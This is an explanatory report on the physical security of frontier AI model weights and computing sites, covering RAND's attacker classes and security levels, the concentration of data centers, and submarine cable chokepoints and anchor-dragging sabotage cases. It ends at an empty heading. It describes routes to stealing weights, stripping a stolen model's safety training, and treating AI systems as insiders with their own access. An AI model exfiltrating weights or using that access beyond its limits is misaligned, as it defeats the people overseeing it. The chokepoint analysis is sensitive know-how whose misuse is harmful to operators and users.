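# Physical chokepoints and the security of AI model weights and computing sites

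## What is being protected, and from whom

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies train these models in very large data centers, some of which need as much electricity as a city. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Physical security in AI covers both the file and the data center. An attacker may copy or alter the file, or may enter the building, bomb it, cut its power or sever the cables that connect it to its users.

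### Weights, training runs and checkpoints

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The American research organization RAND, whose 2024 study supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In practice they are enormous tables of numbers. When a user asks a question, the computer converts the text into numbers and multiplies them through the tables to produce the first "token" of the answer, a fragment somewhat shorter than a word. It then repeats the calculation for each further token. Engineers call this inference, or serving. It requires the weights, suitable chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the tables fit together. RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, so for practical purposes anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can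 run the model.

A training run produces the weights. The software starts from more or less arbitrary numbers, takes in a batch of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, works out the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, applies those changes and repeats the process with another batch. Thousands of chips share the work of every step, so they have to exchange results constantly. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a large run takes weeks or months and that hardware at the newest sites fails daily, sometimes hourly. A single failed machine can start a cascade that halts the whole run. The software therefore saves checkpoints at intervals, each a copy of the weights so far and whatever else the training algorithm needs to continue. After a crash, the run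 can restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then.

A company that sells access to a model must keep its weights online. Requests from outside users pass through a gateway to servers that hold the weights in fast memory, and the chips often have to read through the parameters again for each token. Confidential computing can partly protect the weights by using hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated, even from the machine's operator, while the chip processes it. RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it judged the technology not yet ready for production.

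Using weights costs far less than making them. RAND quoted estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. Those prices are old, but the gap is the reason to steal a model. A thief skips the data collection, the research and the months of computation, and pays only to run the model.

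### The parts of a computing site

A computing site is a data center or campus that trains or runs AI models, together with its power, cooling and network connections. Its core components are accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each accelerator has a stack of fast memory beside it. Short links connect the accelerators within a rack, and a further high-speed network connects the racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. Guo and Tomlinson divide the rest of the computing side by function into storage for training data and models, an access zone that faces the outside world, and a management zone from which administrators configure and monitor the equipment.

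They leave the building and its utilities to other work, although the chips cannot run without them. Electricity comes in through substations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, estimates that cooling and other overhead raise a site's total power demand 20–50% above that of its computers. Coolant carries heat out of the server racks and transfers it to water, which then releases it outdoors, according to Epoch AI. The equipment for power and cooling needs space. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, the planned computer halls cover only about 10% of the ground, by Epoch AI's measurement.

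Optical fiber connects the site to its users and, increasingly, to other sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers may intercept traffic on such long routes. Data bound for another continent usually travels by submarine cable and comes ashore at a landing station, the building where the cable joins the land network. The landing station may be far from any data center and belong to a different company, but it can still be a chokepoint, a place or component whose loss disables much more than itself because few alternatives exist.

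### Two terabytes and a campus

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fit on a portable drive. Accelerators commonly keep each parameter in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes, so the weights come to 10¹² × 2 bytes, or 2 terabytes. The 8-bit formats that are now spreading halve that. RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are easier to watch and harder to move unnoticed than a short document, and it expected models to grow. Size does help against theft over a network, but it helps much less against a person who can walk out with a drive.

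The data center that produced the weights file can't be moved, and rebuilding it could take longer than its owner hopes. AI data centers draw anywhere from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the Abilene site will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 soccer fields, and $32 billion. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) covered a study which predicted that China, where most of the generators and transformers come from, would delay replacement parts after an attack. Nobody has yet seen this happen, but data centers already depend on these suppliers.

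Model weights are easy to copy, so an owner cannot recover control of them after a leak. Copying also makes them hard to destroy, because a model outlasts an attack on a data center if a copy survives elsewhere. The data center itself is hard to duplicate and comparatively easy to destroy. A training run depends on both weights and a site. Its checkpoints can be copied like any other file, but the owner needs another site of similar size with spare capacity to continue from them.

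### Theft, tampering and destruction

Security engineers sort harms to information by what the owner loses, which may be secrecy, integrity or availability.

Theft, usually called exfiltration, destroys a model's secrecy by moving its data out of a protected system without permission. The owner still has the model and may not notice that the thief has it too. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on AI security, points out in the talk *Security* (2025) that the thief can also remove the safety training the developer added before release. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

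An attacker destroys integrity by tampering with the training data, code or weights so that the model performs worse or misbehaves when the attacker wants it to. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which deliberately induced memory errors in graphics processors badly degraded a model's accuracy. Such damage may be hard to recognize as an attack, because defective chips also make arithmetic errors without warning.

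Destroying or disconnecting a computing site takes away its availability. Examples include the 2026 strikes on data centers, cut cables, and attacks on power or cooling systems. Owners notice this harm quickly, and it can happen without exposing any secrets.

Writers use "sabotage" to mean both tampering and wrecking. Nevo's 2025 policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists it alongside theft and malicious modification. Thiergart uses it mainly for corrupting data and models, and argues that it would matter even if China caught up with American developers and had little left to steal. Thiergart's reasoning is that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer who loses days or months at the wrong moment might never regain the lead. This argument depends heavily on AI research accelerating sharply, and Thiergart admits that nobody knows how long a delay would put the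 lead out of reach.

A measure against one harm can make another worse. Suppose that in a given year each copy of the weights has a 2% chance of leaking and a 10% chance of being destroyed, and that these chances are independent. Keeping copies at three sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all to 0.1³, or 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least one leaks to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The percentages are illustrative, but the direction of both changes holds for any such numbers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies, such as backups and leftover training checkpoints, among the routes to theft. Its experts gave state attackers a better than 80% chance of benefiting from such copies at an ordinary technology company.

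Encryption helps, but the owner must then keep the key secret without losing it. At its highest level of protection, RAND would allow no way to recover a lost key, because an attacker could use the recovery route too. An owner who loses that key loses every copy at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent backups. Data centers can fail together too. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that should back each other up, but the 0.1% in the example is far too low if a single event can reach all three sites. Spare copies provide resilience, the ability to keep working or recover after damage, but they also give a thief more copies to find. Hardening makes a site or cable more difficult to damage without adding copies.

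### Attackers and security levels

A site this valuable attracts capable attackers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, treats the sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure whose likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders. The usual way of grading such attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

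The study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most of the categories concern software, passwords, suppliers or the recruitment and coercion of staff. One covers physical attacks, which range from unauthorized access to equipment, through planted devices and defeated locks, to armed break-in and military takeover.

RAND then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies the same scheme to the research ideas behind the models. These ideas are harder to guard than weights because they can leak in a conversation. The table shows each class with RAND's scores for three physical attacks. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

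| Class | Typical attacker | Scale of the operation | Direct physical access | Armed break-in | Military takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person, weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OC4 | Leading states, standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
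| OC5 | Leading states, top priorities | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are rough averages of expert opinion about an attack on an average technology company with only basic security, and the experts disagreed far more about physical attacks than about digital ones. The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to go ahead. Military takeover scores a 2 partly because of the retaliation that would follow, although RAND says the operation itself is not too difficult for a state. Success means progress toward the weights, so criminals can score the minimum even though they can evidently break in. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a data facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND covers theft but not integrity or availability, so it leaves out attackers who only want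 to stop the machines, which they can do without getting inside.

The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the attacker classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers, and so on up to SL5, which could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level keeps the measures of the one below and adds to them. SL2 adds guards and visitor logs, and SL3 adds regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 adds confidential computing and an outbound bandwidth limit, which is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave a protected system. At SL5 nobody enters unsupervised, and the weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. Some designs also require a weight enclave inside one building. The enclave is an isolated part of the network that must contain all systems with direct access to protected weights. A draft *SL5 Standard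 for AI Security* has since adopted RAND's term.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because it thought the two were about equally expensive to stop. Thiergart now extends the term "insider" to AI systems that work inside a company with their own access, as do Guo and Tomlinson.

Estimates of where developers stand on this scale are partly guesswork. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. According to Nevo, who led the RAND study, one reason companies are not further along is that each bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and spending heavily on security puts it at a disadvantage against rivals who spend less. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) holds that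 proven technology is now enough to build SL5 sites that run finished models. These sites require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would be hard to accept for a training run whose engineers need to change the code as they go.

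## Where computing sites and cables are concentrated, and why

Few sites are large enough to train a frontier model, and nearly all the biggest are in the United States. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips. Many of the cables that connect continents run through the same few straits.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power capacity, the power available to the computing hardware itself. It counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 km of each other. The five largest data centers account for about 28% of the total. The table gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed.

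| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The order at the top changes quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still had New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. The power figures are also estimates, many based on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts. More power also doesn't always mean more computing capacity. Abilene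 has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because its chips do more calculations per watt.

The 99 sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a range of 30% to 79%. The top five have 28% of the sites' power. If they have the same share of the computing, they hold about 13% of the world total, or between 8% and 22% across that range. Most AI chips are therefore outside those five, but a training run needs many chips in one place, and the largest sites are growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now exceeds the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used for all its research, training and inference in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*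 (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, still under construction, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Owners, users and countries

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds around a quarter of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

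Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own, so damage to one company's building can interrupt a rival's work.

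The concentration is even greater by country. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Regional clusters

Most data centers do other work besides AI, and they are also concentrated in a small number of places. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that in early 2026 just 20 states or metropolitan areas had 60% of the world's capacity in "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies use. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together had 17%.

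Estimates of Virginia's data center capacity vary widely. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) reports 4,040 megawatts in Northern Virginia at the end of 2025, up 37% in a year. *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World*, from Cushman & Wakefield, another real estate firm, gives 11,300 megawatts for the whole state. The rest of the state can't explain much of that gap, because *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), from JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found 80% of Virginia's data center industry in three northern localities and about half in Loudoun County alone. Presumably the two firms count different kinds of data center.

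New construction is spreading out somewhat. Texas's hyperscale capacity grew 71% in a year, compared with 36% worldwide, and TechInsights reports that Northern Virginia appears less often in new plans than it once did. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. But new locations can also become clusters. West Texas has 2.9 gigawatts under construction, which Cushman & Wakefield says is more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

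### Why sites gather

Training favors a single large site because the chips exchange results at every step. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a round trip takes 10 microseconds across a campus one kilometer wide, but 10 milliseconds between sites 1,000 km apart. The volume of data is often the bigger problem. If two distant sites train a trillion-parameter model together, they might swap corrections after every batch, in files as large as the 2-terabyte weights. Each site must then send 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. Thousands of chips might sit idle for much of that time. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, and some do train across several sites, but a single large campus avoids much of the delay.

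The campus then needs a very large block of power, and few places can supply one soon. Cushman & Wakefield reports that large new power connections take an average of 4.4 years worldwide and about five years in the Americas. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled the economics of siting and found that getting power quickly matters more than electricity prices or tax incentives. In its model, a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, which scales to more than $5 billion for a gigawatt campus. It calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for electricity to open a year sooner. Companies that follow this logic will tend to choose the same places. Epoch AI finds many new sites clustered near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the American Midwest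 and South.

Older clusters grew up around customers and fiber. JLARC traces Northern Virginia's cluster to the mid-20th century, when data-processing companies settled near the federal agencies they worked for. In the 1990s an internet exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another, attracted telecommunications and early internet companies. They brought more fiber, which attracted more data centers, which could share data faster if they were close together. Builders and technicians with relevant experience also gathered there. Since 2010 the state has exempted data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which saved the industry $928 million in fiscal year 2023. JLARC says data center companies consider the exemption an important factor in where they build, although most competing states offer something similar.

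Distance to users matters much less for training than for uses such as financial transactions. JLARC therefore expects some AI data centers to move away from the established markets, and none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia. A training campus may put an enormous amount of computing on one site, far from any older cluster. In Northern Virginia, many companies' buildings depend on the same regional grid and fiber.

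### Submarine cables and shared passages

*How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) lists 607 submarine cable systems in service in September 2026 and another 102 planned. The *2026 Submarine Cable Map* (2026) from TeleGeography, the research firm that employs Burdette, includes planned cables and shows 1,893 landing stations. Many of the cables follow the same paths, so there are fewer alternative routes than there are cables.

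Cables are concentrated mostly for practical reasons. A longer cable costs more to make and lay, and increases signal delay. A cable's owner also needs a landing station with power and a fiber connection inland, and may need permits from several countries. A route that others have already surveyed and that has a landing station is usually quicker and cheaper to use than a new one.

The short cable route between Europe and Asia runs through the Mediterranean, Egypt and the Red Sea. Many cables come ashore on one Egyptian coast, cross the country by land and re-enter the water on the other. Egypt has ten landing stations and ten land crossings in service, according to a promotional passage in TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026). Four further crossings serve three new stations in Sinai. Cables to Asia pass through Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 30 km wide at the southern end of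 the Red Sea, between Yemen and the Horn of Africa. The sea route that avoids the strait goes around Africa.

The Strait of Hormuz is the only entrance by sea to the Persian Gulf. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar lie inside it, so their data must pass through the strait by cable or cross a neighbor's territory. The United Arab Emirates, which shares the top of the Carnegie Endowment's ranking with the United States, also has a coast outside the strait. Farther east, cables that link Hong Kong and much of Southeast Asia with Japan and North America use the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. The Luzon Strait is far wider than Bab el-Mandeb, but earthquakes and underwater landslides can damage cables many kilometers apart. Cables can go south through Indonesian waters instead, but that route is longer and requires different permits.

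### Counting the losses that disconnect a place

The minimum cut, the fewest losses that would disconnect a place, is a better measure of how hard a country is to cut off than the number of cables that reach it. Suppose an island has six cables, three landing at a station in the north and three at a station in the south, and both stations send all their traffic through one exchange in the capital. Losing all six cables or both stations would disconnect the capital from the outside world, but so would losing the exchange alone, so the minimum cut is one.

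A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Karl Menger makes this easier to check. The smallest number of links that must be removed to separate two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no links. The same holds for buildings if the routes share no buildings. A planner who finds three completely separate routes knows that the two points will stay connected after any two losses. If no two routes are completely separate, there is at least one building whose loss would disconnect them.

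Burdette counts 14 transatlantic cable systems but 18 crossings, because some systems, such as Vodafone's Apollo, have two paths with their own landing stations. Closing the Atlantic route by physical damage would therefore take at least 18 cuts. If a fault in a system's shared controls could disable all its paths at once, 14 such faults might be enough. Even then, data could reach Europe the other way around the world, though slowly.

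A data route with several stages is only as resilient as the stage that the fewest failures would sever. New land crossings in Egypt protect against disruption there, but data that then has to pass through Bab el-Mandeb is still exposed to disruption in the strait.

Most of Europe does well on this test. *Securing Europe's Subsea Data Cables* (Besch and Brown, 2024) reports that about 250 active cables, two-thirds of them submarine, connect the European Union to the global internet. It also reports that most European countries could reroute their traffic around a damaged cable, and that in 2021 war games, Russia could not quickly cut the many links between Europe and North America. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus depend on fewer submarine cables and are more exposed. C-Lion1 is Finland's only submarine data cable directly to central Europe, but losing it would not disconnect the country, because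 Finland can also send data through its neighbors.

A place can stay connected but have too little capacity. Suppose a city's four cables carry 40, 30, 20 and 10 terabits per second, and its users need 50. The minimum cut is four, because all four cables must fail to disconnect the city, but losing the two largest leaves only 30 terabits per second. The useful measure is then the smallest number of losses that would bring capacity below what the city needs, which here is two. The same measure applies to training. If a developer has chips in ten places but only one site large enough for its current run, losing that site stops the run.

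### Backups that fail together

The minimum cut measures how many things must fail, but not how likely they are to fail together. Suppose each of two backups has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, about once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from events that strike both, such as a flood or a faulty software update. These common-cause failures happen with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Each backup also has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, so the two fail separately in the same year with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the first answer. In general, if each backup fails with probability p and a fraction β of its failures are shared,

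P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. With realistic values the first term usually dominates, so extra backups help less than one might expect. Adding a third backup exposed to the same events lowers the risk only from 0.108% to just over 0.1%. Halving β to 0.05, perhaps by moving one of the original two backups to another region, lowers the risk to about 0.06%. In the earlier example of three copies of a model's weights, the chance of losing all three would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1% if a tenth of the losses were shared.

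The right number depends on the threat and can be much higher in a war than in ordinary years, so a tenth should not be taken as a standard value. In 2026, Iranian strikes simultaneously disabled two of Amazon's three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Peacetime faults can also affect many buildings. When one power line failed in Northern Virginia in July 2026, data centers with about 3,800 megawatts of demand abruptly disconnected from the grid, according to the grid operator PJM.

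### What public data cannot show

Public data show the broad pattern, but rarely whether a particular backup is really separate. Epoch AI's satellite method can miss sites below about 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard data centers can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Even when Epoch AI knows a building well, it may not know who uses it, because cloud companies often keep their rental arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company and does not give any chips' locations. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China, which could make up about a third of that country's computing capacity, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

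Knowing who uses a site would still not reveal which models it stores, because a company may train a model on one campus, serve it from a dozen others and keep a backup elsewhere. A building's power consumption would not reveal this either, since a small office could hold a complete copy.

Cable data have similar gaps. TeleGeography's count excludes research networks and private government cables. A map of cable systems also doesn't show every duct, the pipe under a street or bridge that holds the fiber on land. Two carriers may rent space in the same duct, so a data center that buys a connection from each may still have a minimum cut of one, because damage to that duct could sever both connections. To find out whether the connections share a duct, the customer has to compare both carriers' detailed route records, which carriers have good reason not to publish, and check again whenever either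 carrier moves its traffic to different fiber.

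## How submarine cables are damaged, and what that does to AI operations

A submarine cable breaks somewhere in the world about every other day, usually because fishing gear or a ship's anchor catches it. Most users never notice, because operators move the traffic to other cables while a repair ship sails to the fault. Governments now suspect that some breaks are deliberate, and since 2025 courts in Taiwan and Finland have convicted seafarers of damaging cables on purpose.

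### How often cables fail

Submarine cables suffer 150–200 faults a year worldwide, according to the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The committee, an industry body, attributes 70–80% of them to accidental human activity, mostly fishing and anchoring. A February 2026 panel covered in Digital Watch's *Panel 2* attributed over 80% to fishing and anchoring. The committee counted more than 170 repairs in 2025, according to *Submarine cable resilence*, a page from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

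Dragged anchors account for about 30% of cable damage, according to a committee paper described in The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*. That leaves roughly 40–50% for fishing and other human activity. Abrasion and natural events such as earthquakes and underwater rockslides cause about 10%, according to Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025). Most damage happens in water less than 200 meters deep, where ships can anchor and trawl.

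The number of submarine cable faults per year has barely changed in 15 years. It averaged 199 from 2010 to 2023, according to *Is It Sabotage?* (Stronge, 2025). The cable network grew from 1 million kilometers in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025. The yearly fault rate has therefore fallen from about two per 10,000 km to about one, partly because companies bury cables better.

Press reports give a different impression because they cover a small and unusual sample. Recorded Future, a security company, found 44 publicly reported cases of cable damage in 2024 and the first half of 2025, when the normal rate would have produced 225 to 300. Another industry tally of public reports rose from 15 incidents in 2023 to 46 in 2024, though some of that rise may reflect closer attention from journalists.

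The committee estimates that deliberate damage, including theft, vandalism and cases where nobody could verify the intent, causes less than 1% of faults, or fewer than two a year. But this is a worldwide average, and an attacker would not spread cuts evenly.

### Deliberate cuts since 1914

Cable cutting is an old wartime practice. In 1914 Britain cut Germany's cables, so German messages had to travel over networks that Britain controlled. In 1917 and 1918 German submarines cut several cables in return, including some that linked Britain, the United States and Portugal. The International Cable Protection Committee believes there has been no verified case of state-sponsored cable sabotage since the Second World War, though it admits it has no data on the question.

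Recent cases of suspected sabotage mostly involve merchant ships that drag an anchor across the seabed. The table lists the main cases since 2023. Most of the details come from Recorded Future and from *Russia's shadow fleet presents a sustained hybrid war threat at sea* (2026) by ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflict. The Red Sea repair times come from Mauldin's *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026), and the latest court outcomes come from gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), Martin's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026) and Mok's *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (2026).

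| Date and place | Damage | Time to repair | Ship | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2023, Baltic | Balticconnector gas pipeline and data cables between Finland and Estonia | About six months for the pipeline | *Newnew Polar Bear* | Hong Kong dropped the main charge in Nov. 2026 |
| Feb. 2024, Red Sea | Three data cables | Six months | Cargo ship hit by a Houthi missile | None reported |
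| Nov. 2024, Baltic | Two data cables | Under two weeks | *Yi Peng 3* | Swedish accident inquiry inconclusive |
| Dec. 2024, Baltic | Four data cables and the Estlink 2 power cable | Under two weeks for data, six to seven months for power | *Eagle S* | Court dismissed the case in Oct. 2025; appeals court revived it in Aug. 2026 |
| Jan. 2025, Taiwan | Four fibers in a trans-Pacific cable | Traffic rerouted at once | *Shun Xing 39* (suspected) | None reported |
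| Jan. 2025, Baltic | Latvia–Sweden data cable | About five weeks | *Vezhen* | Prosecutors ruled it an accident |
| Feb. 2025, Taiwan | Taiwan–Penghu data cable | No loss of service | *Hong Tai 58* | Captain sentenced to three years |
| Sept. 2025, Red Sea | Four data cables | Five months for three; one still out in Mar. 2026 | Not established | None reported |
| Dec. 2025, Baltic | Two Finland–Estonia data cables | Not reported | *Fitburg* | Captain and a crew member jailed in Nov. 2026; captain appealing |
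| Jan. 2026, Baltic | Latvia–Lithuania data cable | Not reported | Suspect ship released | No charges, for lack of evidence |

For 2024 and the first half of 2025, Recorded Future counts four Baltic incidents that damaged eight cables and five incidents around Taiwan that damaged five cables. Together these make up 30% of the damage in its worldwide list. It links at least five of the nine incidents to dragged anchors, and four to ships with Russian or Chinese connections and opaque ownership or suspicious movements. The count may overstate the number of separate events, because the list places a fault on the Baltic C-Lion1 cable on the same day and in the same area as the one linked to the ship *Vezhen*. Taiwan's digital ministry blamed two of the five Taiwanese failures on natural deterioration.

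The *Fitburg* case is the strongest public finding of intent in the Baltic so far. The ship left St. Petersburg for Israel on December 30, 2025, and dragged an anchor chain and the anchor's shank along the seabed for about 130 km. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), they crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaged two cables. The court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left port. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing. At the start of the trial, they said they had believed the anchor was secure, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*.

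Undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz came under threat during and after the 2026 Iran war. Scientific American reported that in May, Iranian officials and state-linked media floated plans to charge fees for the cables and give Iranian firms control of their repair. In October a senior Revolutionary Guards official said Iran could target seven cables beneath the strait, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), though the International Cable Protection Committee counts only five active cable systems there. Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) then described at least four vessels, three of them tankers under US sanctions, that slowed, circled and switched off their tracking near cables. They may have been scouting, but sanctioned tankers also hide their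 positions for commercial reasons.

### Why attribution and prosecution fail

Drag marks on the seabed and records of ships' positions are often enough to identify the ship, but not to establish what its crew intended. The *Yi Peng 3*, a Chinese bulk carrier, dragged its anchor for 333 km over a day and a half, according to DW, and Swedish investigators were confident that it had severed both cables. They could not determine whether the anchor had come loose by itself or the crew had released it. According to The Record's summary, an anchor that came loose would probably have damaged the chain box and the windlass, the machine that hoists the chain, and the investigators found no such damage. But releasing an anchor from a moving ship would have endangered the crew. China kept jurisdiction over the ship and allowed no criminal investigation or recorded interviews aboard, according to Free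 Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025).

Even if investigators can prove what a crew intended, they still have to find out who, if anyone, gave the order. Many suspect ships belong to Russia's "shadow fleet", aging vessels that carry sanctioned oil under foreign flags and are owned through shell companies. ACLED cites data showing that 2,313 Russian-affiliated ships visited the Baltic in the year to February 2025, and that only 436 flew the Russian flag. The 2,313 ships stopped transmitting on the public tracking system more than 16,000 times, or about seven times per ship, so a tracking gap near a broken cable is weak evidence.

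The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is another obstacle to prosecution. Outside territorial waters, only the state where the ship is registered and the home states of the accused can prosecute over an "incident of navigation". The Helsinki District Court relied on this rule when it dismissed the *Eagle S* case. It found that the anchor had dropped because its securing mechanism failed, and that the officers' alleged negligence concerned their duties on board. Under the rule, only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could have tried them.

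The appeals court disagreed. According to Martin, it accepted that the first drop could have been an accident. But when Finnish authorities contacted the ship, the crew falsely said that both anchors were up, and the ship then dragged one for about another 90 km, severing four more cables. The court held that this was no longer an accident, and that the offense took place in Finland because the harm occurred there. The Helsinki court reasoned similarly in the *Fitburg* case. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reports that the court claimed jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and had consequences in Finland, even though the crew lowered the anchor in Russian waters.

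Under this reasoning, Finland's right to hold a trial depends partly on intent, which is also the main thing the trial has to establish. Negligent crews may still escape punishment. Crews that damaged cables deliberately may also escape it if they leave before the courts decide whether Finland can try them. The three *Eagle S* officers had already left Finland when their case was revived.

If the flag state does prosecute, it may not do so vigorously. Hong Kong detained the *Newnew Polar Bear*'s captain in 2024, but prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge two years later, saying they could not find key witnesses. The captain admitted two minor navigation offenses and was fined about $500, according to Mok, for an incident that caused more than $50 million in damage. Civil claims may not recover much either. The owners of Estlink 2 want about €105 million from the three *Eagle S* officers,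 who are very unlikely to have it.

### Sabotage or accident

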